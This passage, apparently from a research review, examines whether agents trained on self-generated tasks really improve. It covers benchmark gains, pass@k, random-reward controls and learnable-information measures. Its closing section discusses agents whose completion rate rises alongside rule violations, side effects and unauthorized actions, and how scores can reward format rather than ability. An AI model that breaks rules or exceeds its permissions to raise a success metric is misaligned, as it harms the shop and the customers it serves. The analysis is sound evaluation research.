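The AgentEvolver experiments come close to meeting these requirements. Zhai and colleagues trained some agents on the benchmarks' own tasks, some on generated tasks and some on a mixture, then tested them all on AppWorld and the multi-turn part of BFCL v3. AppWorld counts a task as done only if the result passes all the programmed tests. BFCL checks after every turn that the system is in the right state and that the agent has made the necessary calls. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over eight attempts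 per task. The share is calculated from the other columns.

| Agent and benchmark | Untrained | Real tasks | Generated tasks | Mixture | Share of available gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, AppWorld | 1.8 | 16.1 | 23.2 | 21.8 | 150% |
| 7 billion parameters, BFCL | 29.8 | 58.8 | 49.0 | 65.3 | 66% |
| 14 billion parameters, AppWorld | 18.0 | 46.1 | 44.3 | 48.4 | 94% |
| 14 billion parameters, BFCL | 41.6 | 68.6 | 60.3 | 73.0 | 69% |

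Generated tasks produced large gains in all four cases. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the results were close to those from real tasks, as Zhai and colleagues say, but the individual benchmarks differed more. The smaller agent averaged 36.1% after training on generated tasks and 37.5% after training on real ones. With generated tasks, it scored 7.1 points higher on AppWorld and 9.8 points lower on BFCL than with real ones.

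The smaller agent may have learned more from generated AppWorld tasks because real ones gave it so little to learn from. If it succeeds in 1.8% of attempts and all tasks are equally hard, only about 14% of its groups of eight contain a success. With pass-or-fail rewards, the other groups would contribute nothing to a GRPO update. The judge for the generated tasks gave graded scores, so failed attempts could still receive different rewards. For the larger agent, which starts at 18%, about 80% of groups would contain both successes and failures, and it did slightly better on AppWorld after training on real tasks. This explanation fits the figures, but a difference in the number or difficulty of the training tasks could also produce the pattern.

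The larger agent solved about as many tasks at least once in eight attempts after training on generated tasks as after training on real ones (68.8% against 68.0%, averaged over the two benchmarks). However, its average success rate per attempt was five points lower after generated tasks (52.3% against 57.4%), so it solved tasks less consistently.

The mixture did better than real tasks alone in all four cases, by 2.3 to 6.5 points. This is the most relevant comparison for a developer who already has real tasks. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to the greater diversity of the combined data, but more training tasks of any sort might have had a similar effect.

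In these experiments, Qwen-Plus, a stronger model than the agents, explored the environments and wrote the tasks. The judge was also much larger than the agents. The results therefore show that a strong model can train a weaker one by setting tasks and grading its attempts, without showing it any answers to copy. Zhai and colleagues did not test whether a model with 7 billion parameters could train itself this way, and they list a version in which one model performs all the roles as future work.

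### Lessons kept in memory

AgentEvolver can also store what it learns as text. A model extracts short lessons from earlier attempts and notes when to use each one. One lesson for AppWorld is to read a function's documentation before calling it, especially before deleting or changing anything. The system finds the five most relevant lessons for a new task and refines them before adding any to the prompt.

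With such lessons and no change to its weights, the larger agent's success rate on the benchmarks' development tasks (the ones researchers use while building a system) rose from 17.3% to 20.2% on AppWorld and from 33.0% to 41.5% on BFCL. These gains are much smaller than those from training.

The lessons can also guide training. In half of the training attempts, the prompt included a lesson, which the system deleted before updating the weights so that the agent would learn the behaviour without needing the reminder. This raised the larger agent's success rate from 51.5% to 64.7% on AppWorld's development tasks, but only from 44.3% to 45.4% on the test tasks. Part of the difference may be because Zhai and colleagues had studied the method's settings on development tasks, though the two experiments may also have used different training tasks. On BFCL, the gain was 2.5 points in both experiments.

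The full system, with lessons and step-by-step rewards, reached 32.4% on AppWorld and 57.9% on BFCL with the smaller agent, and 48.7% and 66.5% with the larger. These scores are close to or above those of agents trained on real tasks, but those agents had neither addition, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the training tasks.

### One small model in every role

Zhou and colleagues ran a stricter test of self-improvement, in which Llama-3.1-8B wrote the tasks and verifiers, attempted the tasks and, during training, played the customers. They then tested the model on existing benchmark tasks in four environments, with GPT-4o as the customer where one was needed. Its average success rate across the four rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE), which lacks their method's exploration and verifiers, reached only 12.9%.

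More than 60% of the total gain came from Web Browsing, where the agent looks for information on a set of artificial web pages. Success there rose from 16.2% to 44.9%. In Calculation, it rose from 20.3% to 31.8%. In the shop, it rose from 8.9% to 13.0%, so the trained agent still failed most customers.

The results for the fourth environment, airline customer service, are based on very few successes. The published percentages fit a test of 30 tasks with four attempts each. If so, the untrained model's 2.5% is three successes in 120 attempts, and the 4.2% for the model trained by self-challenging is five. The PAE-trained model had no successes, so the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts fell from the untrained model's 10% to 0%, a loss of three tasks. If attempts were independent, a model with a true success rate of 2.5% would fail all 120 about one time in twenty. The airline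 results are therefore weak evidence that PAE does harm and even weaker evidence that self-challenging helps.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the small model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 41.3% on the four environments. The student reached 32.2% with self-challenging tasks and 30.1% with PAE tasks. The difference was 2.1 points, compared with 10.6 without a teacher. The student trained on both the teacher's successes and its failures, and training on the successes alone lowered the result to 27.8%.

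The training algorithm also mattered. The main self-improvement results came from imitating successful attempts collected beforehand. In Calculation, reinforcement learning with fresh attempts raised success to 43.2% on the same tasks, almost twice the gain from imitation and equal to the student's result with the large teacher. But it was less stable, and in one run with GRPO, success suddenly dropped to 0% at the end of training. A modest test result may therefore be due as much to the training method as to the training tasks.

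Zhou and colleagues did not train an agent on the benchmarks' own tasks, so we don't know what share of the available gain the generated tasks achieved. The closest comparison is with an agent trained on inspected tasks for Calculation. That agent performed better, but its training tasks were not real either, since Llama-3.1-8B wrote them from handwritten examples. The gap between the agents shows that better tasks were possible, but not how far the generated tasks fell short of real ones.

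### More tasks or more attempts

A developer with a fixed amount of computing time can use it for new tasks or for more attempts at existing ones. Zhou and colleagues compared these options in the Calculation environment by training agents on 200, 400 or 800 generated tasks, with varying numbers of attempts at each.

More attempts always raised success on the training tasks, and the highest success there came from many attempts at few tasks. On the real test tasks, more attempts slightly lowered success with 200 training tasks and barely raised it with 400. Success on the training and test tasks rose together only with 800 training tasks.

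An agent that practises the same 200 tasks many times can learn details that apply only to them, such as a particular sequence of calls. A small set also covers fewer kinds of problem. If one kind makes up 1% of what the generator writes, a set of 200 tasks has a 13% chance of containing none, while a set of 800 contains eight on average. A test on held-out generated tasks would help distinguish these two explanations from a mismatch between generated and real tasks.

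Generating a new task took more compute than making a new attempt. For Calculation, generating 800 tasks took eight hours on eight processors, and making 12,000 attempts took 24 hours, so one task took as much compute as five attempts. In the shop environment, where few tasks passed the filter, one task took as much compute as twenty attempts. In Calculation, extra attempts at 200 tasks did not help, regardless of how much compute they used.

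The number of training tasks needed varies between systems. Zhai and colleagues report a success rate of 40.3% after training on only 100 generated tasks, with progressively smaller gains at 200 and 500. That figure matches the smaller agent's rate on AppWorld when a task counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, so it is probably not an average success rate. A stronger model wrote the tasks, and the agent made fresh attempts as it learned. Either could make a small set of tasks more effective.

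Adding more tasks yields diminishing returns in larger training sets too. A phone agent that Ramrakhya and colleagues trained with AutoPlay on 5,000 generated tasks scored 38.2% on AndroidWorld. A model of the same size trained on about 20,000 tasks scored 40.1%. The 1.9-point gain is smaller than the margin of about three points reported for the first score.

### Phones and desktop computers

Ramrakhya and colleagues tested AutoPlay with several model sizes on AndroidWorld and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. They trained a separate agent for each benchmark, and both benchmarks check success from the true state of the device. On AndroidWorld, the success rate rose from 19.5% to 40.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.0% to 47.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model. On OSWorld, it rose from 3.7% to 11.4% for the smaller model and from 4.4% to 14.5% for the larger one.

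The GPT-4o system that these agents imitated scored 43.1% on AndroidWorld, using another model, UI-TARS-1.5, to locate where to click on the phone's screen. The smaller agent did not reach that score, but the larger one exceeded it, probably in part because a judge had removed attempts that appeared to fail.

After imitation learning, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 34.2% on AndroidWorld. Reinforcement learning on its own attempts at AutoPlay tasks, judged by a 32-billion-parameter model, raised this to 39.9%. The share of test tasks it solved at least once in five attempts rose only from 52.2% to 53.4%.

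Ramrakhya and colleagues compare their agents with UI-TARS models, which were trained on large amounts of human-annotated data. On AndroidWorld, the 7-billion-parameter AutoPlay agent scored 40.1%, compared with 26.4% for UI-TARS-1.5 of the same size. On OSWorld, it scored 11.4%, compared with 24.5% for UI-TARS-1.5. The models differ in much more than their training tasks, so neither result shows how generated tasks compare with real ones for training. AutoPlay's phone agent also benefited indirectly from human annotation, because UI-TARS-1.5 chose the click positions in the attempts it learned to imitate.

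These agents also practised in the same apps that the benchmarks use. This is a fair test for a developer who knows which apps an agent will use, but it doesn't measure how well the agent would do in other apps.

### Practice in an unfamiliar game

In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team tried self-improvement in a game that its agent had not trained on. The agent is built on a Gemini model and plays three-dimensional games by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It first learned from recorded play in other games, most of it by people, and then practised in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village.

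In the full method, Gemini proposes tasks that look achievable from the current situation and scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions to match people's preferences in a small set of recordings. To study improvement separately from task writing, the team first used a fixed list of tasks set by people, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire or sleeping in a shelter. Over successive rounds, the agent's scores rose above 50 across the whole list and approached human players' scores, exceeding them in some cases.

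That experiment shows that an agent can improve through practice when another model supplies the reward. It does not measure transfer from generated tasks, because people set the tasks and the team scored the agent on the same ones it had practised. Gemini also supplied both the training rewards and the scores, so a rise in its scores is good evidence of better play only if results on a separate check, such as the programmed tests the team used elsewhere in ASKA, also improve.

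The team also measured whether learning to play games had damaged other abilities. The fully trained agent scored 15.4% lower than the original Gemini model on competition mathematics, 19.5% lower on graduate-level science questions and 8.4% lower on programming, losses the team considers modest. Self-generated tasks may not have caused them, because the training included a great deal of human play, but they show why a test of transfer should include things the model could already do.

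### When the environment changes

Training an agent in one environment and testing it in another shows whether it has learned general skills or only how to use a particular set of tools. Zhai and colleagues tested the agents trained on generated AppWorld tasks on BFCL, and did the reverse with the agents trained for BFCL.

The larger agent trained on AppWorld had the best result. It scored 56.0% on BFCL, compared with 41.6% untrained and 60.3% after training on generated BFCL tasks, so training on AppWorld produced 77% of the gain from training on BFCL tasks. The smaller agent rose from 29.8% to 36.1% on the same test, a third of the corresponding gain.

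Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Training for BFCL raised the larger agent's success on AppWorld from 18.0% to 22.9%, which is 19% of the gain from AppWorld practice. The smaller agent's success fell from 1.8% to 1.2%, a drop too small to establish harm. It gained nothing useful on AppWorld, even though the same training raised its BFCL score by 19 points.

The difference may arise because an AppWorld agent has to search long lists of mostly irrelevant functions and work out how to use the right ones. This skill could help on BFCL, but practice on BFCL might not teach it. No experiment tested this explanation, and the direction of transfer may depend on details specific to these two environments.

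To test whether practice in several environments has a cumulative benefit, Zhou and colleagues compared one model trained on the generated tasks from all four environments with four models trained separately. The joint model averaged 23.0% and the separate models 23.5%. The joint model was slightly better in Web Browsing, slightly worse in Calculation and the shop, and equal in Airline. If practice in the different environments had built many of the same skills, the joint model should have benefited from its extra practice.

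The transcripts suggest why it didn't. Much of what the agents had learned was specific to one environment, for example that a hotel-booking function requires its inputs to be named, or that a customer-service agent should ask for an email address and postcode before opening an account. However, the joint model lost little by learning all four environments together, so a developer could train one agent instead of four. The experiment doesn't show how the model would perform in a fifth environment, because it was tested only in environments where it had practised.

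### From code to mathematics

Absolute Zero produced the largest reported gains in a subject absent from training. Zhao and colleagues trained models only on Python puzzles that the models wrote themselves, then tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose 10.9 points, from 27.5% to 38.4%. The average for Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a version specialised in programming, rose 15.2 points, from 23.9% to 39.1%, with gains on all six benchmarks.

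Zhao and colleagues contrast these gains with those of six models that other groups had trained on curated coding problems, whose mathematics scores rose by an average of only 0.65 points. This comparison overstates the advantage of self-generated puzzles, because four of the six models started from a version of Qwen that already averaged 37.0% in mathematics and had less room to improve. The two that started from the Coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. The 15.2-point gain from self-generated puzzles is still more than three times as large, but the groups also used different training methods, so the tasks may not be the only cause of the difference.

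Two other models began from the same starting point as the first Absolute Zero model but trained on curated mathematics examples. The one trained on 8,500 examples reached 38.5%, and the one trained on 57,000 reached 41.6%. Training on self-made code puzzles did as well as training on the smaller mathematics set and somewhat worse than training on the larger one, though different groups again ran the experiments.

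The gain in mathematics varied greatly with the model's size and family. Among the Coder models, it was 7.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 15.2 with 7 billion and 22.8 with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.4 points, from 3.4% to 6.8%, and training it on curated mathematics problems instead raised its score only slightly more, to 7.2%.

The gains also differed between runs of the same method. In *CompassPlay*, the same Coder model gained about seven points on a different set of mathematics benchmarks, averaged over three runs. Some of the tests that Zhao and colleagues used are small. The scores on the two sets of AIME competition problems are consistent with 30 problems per set, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points to a set's score. The improvement on the larger benchmarks is harder to attribute to chance.

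In programming, the subject closest to the puzzles, the same two models improved by only 3.2 and 5.0 points on coding tests written by people. Gains can evidently be larger in subjects less like the practice tasks, so the size of a gain doesn't measure how similar the practice and test tasks are.

### The results together

The table shows success rates (%) on tests from outside the training loop. It includes two results described earlier, including the attempt to improve software repair with R-Zero. It leaves out the practice in ASKA, where Gemini supplied the scores. The last column shows results for the same starting model after training on real or curated tasks, where a comparison exists.

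| System and model | Test | Before | After generated tasks | After real or curated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues, 7B | AppWorld | 1.8 | 23.2 | 16.1 |
| Same, 7B | BFCL | 29.8 | 49.0 | 58.8 |
| Same, 14B | AppWorld | 18.0 | 44.3 | 46.1 |
| Same, 14B | BFCL | 41.6 | 60.3 | 68.6 |
| Same, 7B trained on AppWorld | BFCL | 29.8 | 36.1 | – |
| Same, 7B trained on BFCL | AppWorld | 1.8 | 1.2 | – |
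| Same, 14B trained on AppWorld | BFCL | 41.6 | 56.0 | – |
| Same, 14B trained on BFCL | AppWorld | 18.0 | 22.9 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, 8B, no teacher | Four environments | 12.0 | 23.5 | – |
| PAE, 8B, no teacher | Four environments | 12.0 | 12.9 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, 8B with 70B teacher | Four environments | 12.0 | 32.2 | – |
| Ramrakhya and colleagues, 7B | AndroidWorld | 19.5 | 40.1 | – |
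| Same, 7B | OSWorld | 3.7 | 11.4 | – |
| Same, 72B | AndroidWorld | 35.0 | 47.9 | – |
| Same, 72B | OSWorld | 4.4 | 14.5 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen 7B | Six mathematics benchmarks | 27.5 | 38.4 | 38.5 and 41.6 (mathematics) |
| Same, Qwen 7B Coder | Six mathematics benchmarks | 23.9 | 39.1 | 27.5 and 28.5 (coding) |
| SPADE, 30B | BFCL, multi-turn | 49.0 | 54.7 | – |
| R-Zero, adapted by Xiao and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 42.6 | 41.8 | – |

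## Whether the gains are new ability

Suppose a shop agent satisfied 20% of customers before training on tasks it generated itself, and 40% afterwards. It may have learned to do things it couldn't do before, become more reliable at things it could sometimes do already, or only stopped making badly formed function calls. Any of these could produce the same score, but the agent's prospects for further improvement depend on which one happened.

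### Rival explanations of a higher score

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| New skill | The agent solves tasks that the untrained model fails even in a great many tries |
| Elicitation (existing abilities used more reliably) | Success on the first try rises much more than success within many tries, and a better prompt or an uninformative reward may give part of the gain |
| Answer format or tool syntax | The gain shrinks if a more lenient program scores the same outputs, or if the untrained model gets examples of the right format |
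| Knowledge from a stronger helper | The gain shrinks if the model writes and scores its own tasks |
| Test material seen in pretraining | The gain appears on old benchmarks but not on ones written after the model |

Several of these can contribute to one result. In the AgentEvolver experiments, for example, stronger models wrote and judged the tasks, so some of the gain may have come from those models.

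A change in answer format can account for a large share of a measured gain. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) studied models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems, not self-generated ones. Many scoring programs give credit only for answers inside a typeset box. On one question, an untrained model wrote that the correct answer was B, and its trained successor put the B in a box, so only the second answer would get credit. For four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, the usual programs reported an average gain of 22.5 points on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. A program that accepted either form found a gain of 4.0 points in the same outputs, so 82% of the reported gain came from format.

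That share doesn't hold for every model or type of problem. Lyu found almost no format gain for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, both models already put their answers in the box, and scoring with programs that read only boxes also showed almost no format gain. Format may therefore explain little of Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics, but re-scoring its stored outputs would be an easy way to check.

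For agents, the nearest equivalent is tool syntax. Zhou and colleagues' agents learned, among other things, that a hotel-booking function requires named inputs. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt. A fair baseline for a shop agent would likewise be the untrained model with a few examples of correct function calls.

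### One try and many tries

To separate new skill from elicitation, researchers often give a model many tries at each task and count the task as solved if any try succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a task on 2% of single tries has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 tries and a 92% chance in 128. Training that raises its single-try success rate to 60% makes that rate thirty times as high, but the model could already usually find the solution within 128 tries before training.

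Over a whole test, the two measures can rank models differently. Consider three hypothetical models and 100 tasks:

| Model | Success per try | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% on 80 tasks, 0% on the rest | 8% | 80% |
| Trained, more reliable | 60% on 70 tasks, 0% on the rest | 42% | 70% |
| Trained, new skill | 40% on 95 tasks, 0% on the rest | 38% | 95% |

Only the third model solves tasks that the untrained model couldn't. The second has the best single-try score, but it solves no new tasks and can no longer solve ten that the untrained model could.

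In practice $p$ is unknown. Researchers make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ successes, and calculate how many of the possible selections of $k$ attempts contain a success:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This estimate is right on average, whereas putting $c/n$ into the simpler formula gives a figure that is too low on average.

Results at large $k$ still need careful interpretation. A model that fails 128 times in a row may have a success rate of up to about 2.3%, since at that rate it would fail all 128 attempts 5% of the time. Guessing can also inflate the score. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 128 random guesses have a 12% chance of including the right one.

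On long tasks, new skill is hard to distinguish from elicitation. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the task in 0.08% of attempts and has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 128. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time. Measured by pass@128, this looks like a new ability, although the agent has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

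### The ceiling on Absolute Zero

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) applied this test to Absolute Zero, the system that trains on its own Python puzzles. It compared trained and untrained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, at 3 and 7 billion parameters, on two sets of short programming problems (MBPP+ and HumanEval+) and on AIME competition mathematics. The trained models did better than the untrained ones with few tries but worse with many, as elicitation predicts. However, this deficit at large $k$ was not statistically significant. The results therefore show no sign that self-play expanded the range of problems the models could solve, but they don't establish that it narrowed that range either.

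Other measurements fit this reading. The solver's outputs became less varied during training, as they usually do in reinforcement learning. The generator's questions became harder over the run, as Chae and colleagues found when they tested both 7-billion-parameter models on 800 questions sampled across it. But harder questions alone evidently didn't measurably widen the solver's range.

They also argue that the training method itself imposes a ceiling. They describe each update as a reweighting of the answers the model already gives:

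$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,w_t(y,x)}{Z_t(x)}$$

Here $\pi_t(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to task $x$ after $t$ updates, $w_t$ is larger for answers that earned more reward, and $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer with probability zero stays at zero, because multiplication can't raise it. If the base model gives zero probability to every correct answer, self-play will never produce one.

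Taken exactly, this rules out very little, because a language model gives nearly every string of text a nonzero probability. Chae and colleagues therefore add a version for very unlikely answers, in which one update can multiply their total probability by at most a fixed factor. They conclude that this probability stays negligible, but the increases can compound, and a factor of 1.1 allows growth of almost 14,000 times over 100 updates.

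The formula also treats each task separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all tasks. Absolute Zero's mathematics scores rose although it never practised mathematics, so training must have changed its answers to tasks it had never attempted. The measurements are better evidence of a ceiling than the proof is, but they cover only one system and two fairly small models.

Under this argument, a model can still get past the ceiling if, for example, it trains on another model's outputs or is given new tools. Imitating a stronger teacher can therefore give a model abilities it lacked, though they don't come from the self-generated tasks.

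### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to be correct. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO on a fixed set of problems and changing only the reward rule. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

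| Which attempts get a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those that match an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The second row resembles R-Zero's majority vote, so a large gain from voting on such a model is weak evidence that the votes were right.

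Much of the gain came from a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 61% of those answers and 28% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to almost 96%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift alone would have added about ten points, roughly half the gain. Making the model begin each answer by saying it would use Python added 15 points without any training.

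Most other model families didn't benefit from random or wrong rewards. Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect was much weaker on AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than any of the models. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, while the alternatives changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

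### Why random rewards can work

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, GRPO's limit on how far an update can shift a probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A word with probability 0.9 can fall no lower than 0.72, but the limit doesn't restrict how far it can rise, because the upper limit of 1.08 exceeds the maximum probability of 1. Random updates up and down therefore don't cancel, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to write. When Shao's team removed clipping, accuracy no longer rose reliably, and some runs improved or got worse by chance.

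According to Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), *Exploration vs Exploitation* (late 2025) finds the clipping effect too small to explain the gains, attributes them to the strength of the starting model, and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to test problems in the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

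Memorised problems can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared a version of OLMo2 saved at the end of general pretraining with one saved soon after its developers switched to a curated, more task-focused mix of data. Both versions trained on identical sets of answers with identical random rewards, in 16 runs per combination. With answers written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. The quality of the answers can't explain that difference, so something in the later version must have made it more responsive to the training.

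The most striking figures come from the best runs. One run of the later version went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain in that set of runs was only 4.5 points. Choosing the best run by its test score also introduces information about correct answers, which the random reward did not provide.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random text. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. In some runs, the model therefore improved without correct rewards or real problems, as long as the prompt indicated the kind of task.

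### A control for self-generated training

A developer who wants to know what self-generated tasks contributed should therefore repeat the run with rewards that don't depend on correctness. Suppose a model scores 40% before training, and separate copies score 52% when trained with coin-flip rewards, 55% when rewarded only for well-formed answers, and 60% when rewarded for correct answers. Only 5 of the 20 points gained then depend on rewarding correct answers.

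The control runs should reuse the tasks from the full run. When rewards are assigned by coin flip, every task appears to have a success rate near one half, so a generator rewarded for medium difficulty would get nearly the maximum reward for anything it wrote. The comparison would then mix the effects of bad rewards with the effects of bad tasks. A further run with meaningless tasks would test whether task content matters.

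Gupta and Joshi recommend including random-reward and format-reward baselines, using benchmarks newer than the models, and testing several model families. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. They also recommend reporting results for individual problems, because averages can hide losses. In one study they review, models trained on self-generated rewards lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%, while single-try accuracy stayed level or rose.

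The weak-judge runs in AgentEvolver and the Proposer-Agent-Evaluator runs by Zhou and colleagues come close to a control with random rewards. Neither produced much improvement, which suggests that reward quality matters for agents. Neither comparison is exact, because a poor judge can mislead an agent in ways that random rewards can't. Even correct rewards may teach mostly tool syntax rather than new ability.

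### Evidence that training can reach further

The strongest evidence for new ability comes from long runs. In Self-Guided Self-Play, the theorem-proving system, the solver proved almost a tenth of the targets that ordinary reinforcement learning had never proved. The untrained model might still have found some of those proofs with enough tries. If its success rate were one in 10,000, 1,600 attempts would have only about a 15% chance of finding a proof. But if practice on easier theorems makes such rare successes reliable, calling the result "only elicitation" understates what the training did.

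Chae and colleagues also mention a method that rewrites human-supplied questions from existing datasets. Its developers report gains at large $k$ as well as small. Like Self-Guided Self-Play, which starts from supplied theorems, this method starts from outside material. These results therefore show that generated tasks can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, but not that a model can achieve this without outside material.

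### Learnable information

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that improvement continues only if each round's data contains more learnable information than the previous round's. Learnable information is structure that a model of limited size and computing time can pick up and reuse. It is measured using the shortest two-part description of the data, which consists of a model and whatever that model fails to predict. The length of the model part, called *epiplexity*, is the amount of learnable information, and the rest looks like noise to that model.

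Nobody can find the shortest description exactly, so they estimate epiplexity by training a model on the data and adding up how much better it gets at predicting each piece:

$$S\approx\sum_i\log_2\frac{p_{\text{final}}(z_i)}{p_{\text{before}}(z_i)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the $i$-th token (a word or part of one), $p_{\text{before}}(z_i)$ is the probability the model gives that token just before training on it, and $p_{\text{final}}(z_i)$ is the probability the finished model gives it. Each term is the number of bits by which the model's prediction loss on the token has fallen. Random digits have a loss of about 3.3 bits each before and after training, so their total is near zero. One sentence repeated a thousand times also scores low, because the model learns it almost at once. Puzzles with a shared structure score high. If the loss over a million tokens averages 2.5 bits per token under $p_{\text{before}}$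 and 1.5 under $p_{\text{final}}$, the total is a million bits.

Liu, Qi and colleagues applied the measure to Absolute Zero's three types of puzzle. Puzzles that require writing a program to fit given inputs and outputs contained far more learnable information than those that require finding a missing input or output. Stronger generators also produced puzzles with more learnable information, but the researchers count training on a stronger model's tasks as distillation, not self-improvement. During a self-play run, the measure fluctuated sharply instead of rising, and the solver got worse.

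This is consistent with their condition but doesn't confirm it. Confirming it would take a run in which learnable information rose every round and the model kept improving. The measure also ignores whether the information is useful for the target task. A collection of chess games has plenty of learnable structure, but a shop agent would learn nothing about refunds from it. Liu, Qi and colleagues accept that the measure can't replace task accuracy and that few others have validated it.

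Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, use the same phrase for a different quantity. After each round, they fit a small language model to that round's questions and answers. They then compare how badly it predicts the next round's data with how badly it predicts the data it was fitted to:

$$C_t=\bar\ell_{t-1}(\mathcal D_t)-\bar\ell_{t-1}(\mathcal D_{t-1})$$

$\mathcal D_t$ is the data from round $t$, and $\bar\ell_{t-1}$ is the average prediction loss under the model fitted to round $t-1$. If that model fits perfectly, $C_t$ equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rounds plus the change in entropy (variety). A new but narrower set of tasks can therefore score zero. Suppose one round is half returns and half exchanges, and the next is nine tenths exchanges. The divergence is 0.53 bits, but entropy falls by the same amount, so $C_t$ is zero despite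 the large change in the mix.

$C_t$ worked well as a warning signal. In a 15-round run of R-Zero, it reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 before falling to 28.9% by the end. Success within eight tries also fell, from 75.4% to 55.6%, so the late rounds reduced the model's ability rather than just making its answers more uniform. Across six methods, the warning came one to four rounds before the peak, though one of them, R-Diverse, was still improving when Li and colleagues stopped it after five rounds. Stopping each run after two consecutive low values of $C_t$ raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a point of what choosing the best checkpoint from the test results would have achieved.

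Stopping in time preserves gains but doesn't add to them. Wang and colleagues continued past the stopping point with added outside data, which raised their method's average mathematics score by another 2.1 points.

### What an elicited gain is worth

Customers care mostly about reliability. An agent that can handle a return in only one of 50 attempts is useless in a shop, because it can't try 50 refunds and keep the best. An elicited gain is worth less when users can easily check the results. A programmer with good automated tests could run an agent with a 20% success rate five times and get a working repair 67% of the time without any training.

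Elicited gains are weaker evidence of future progress because they are limited by what the model can already sometimes do. In the example with 100 tasks, the untrained model can solve 80, so training that only makes it more reliable can't raise single-try success above 80%. The rise from 8% to 42% is already almost half of the possible gain. The reinforcement-learning gain of Ramrakhya and colleagues' phone agent also looks mostly like elicitation, since single-try success rose far more than success within five tries. More training of the same kind might raise the single-try score to the five-try score, or somewhat higher, since five tries can miss tasks that the agent sometimes solves.

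## What self-made tasks leave out of the intended objective

A shop agent that has doubled its success rate may still be worse to deploy, because a benchmark score is a different target from what the shop and its customers want. They want the agent to complete returns, but also to decline refunds that the rules forbid, ask before cancelling an order that the customer may not have meant, open only the accounts it has permission to open, and leave the rest of the database alone.

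### A score and the intended objective

Let $V_\theta(g)$ be the probability that the agent completes task $g$, and $H_\theta(g)$ the probability that it does something it shouldn't along the way, such as breaking a rule or causing a side effect. If one such violation costs as much as $c$ completed tasks are worth, the intended objective is

$$J_{\text{intended}}(\theta)=\sum_g p_{\text{target}}(g)\,\big(V_\theta(g)-c\,H_\theta(g)\big)$$

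Suppose training raises the completion rate from 40% to 60% and the violation rate from 2% to 6%. A benchmark that records only completion shows a gain of 20 percentage points. The intended objective is the completion rate minus $c$ times the violation rate, where $c$ is the number of completed tasks needed to offset one violation. If $c$ is 3, the objective also rises, from 0.34 to 0.42. If $c$ is 5, it stays the same, and if $c$ is 10, it falls from 0.20 to zero. The right value of $c$ depends on the shop, and no benchmark can measure it.

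According to Cai and colleagues, a gain in reward also increases value to users if it is large enough relative to a known limit on how far the two can differ. For example, if average reward is always within 0.1 of average value to users, any measured gain above 0.2 is a real gain. The limit has to hold for the agent both before and after training.

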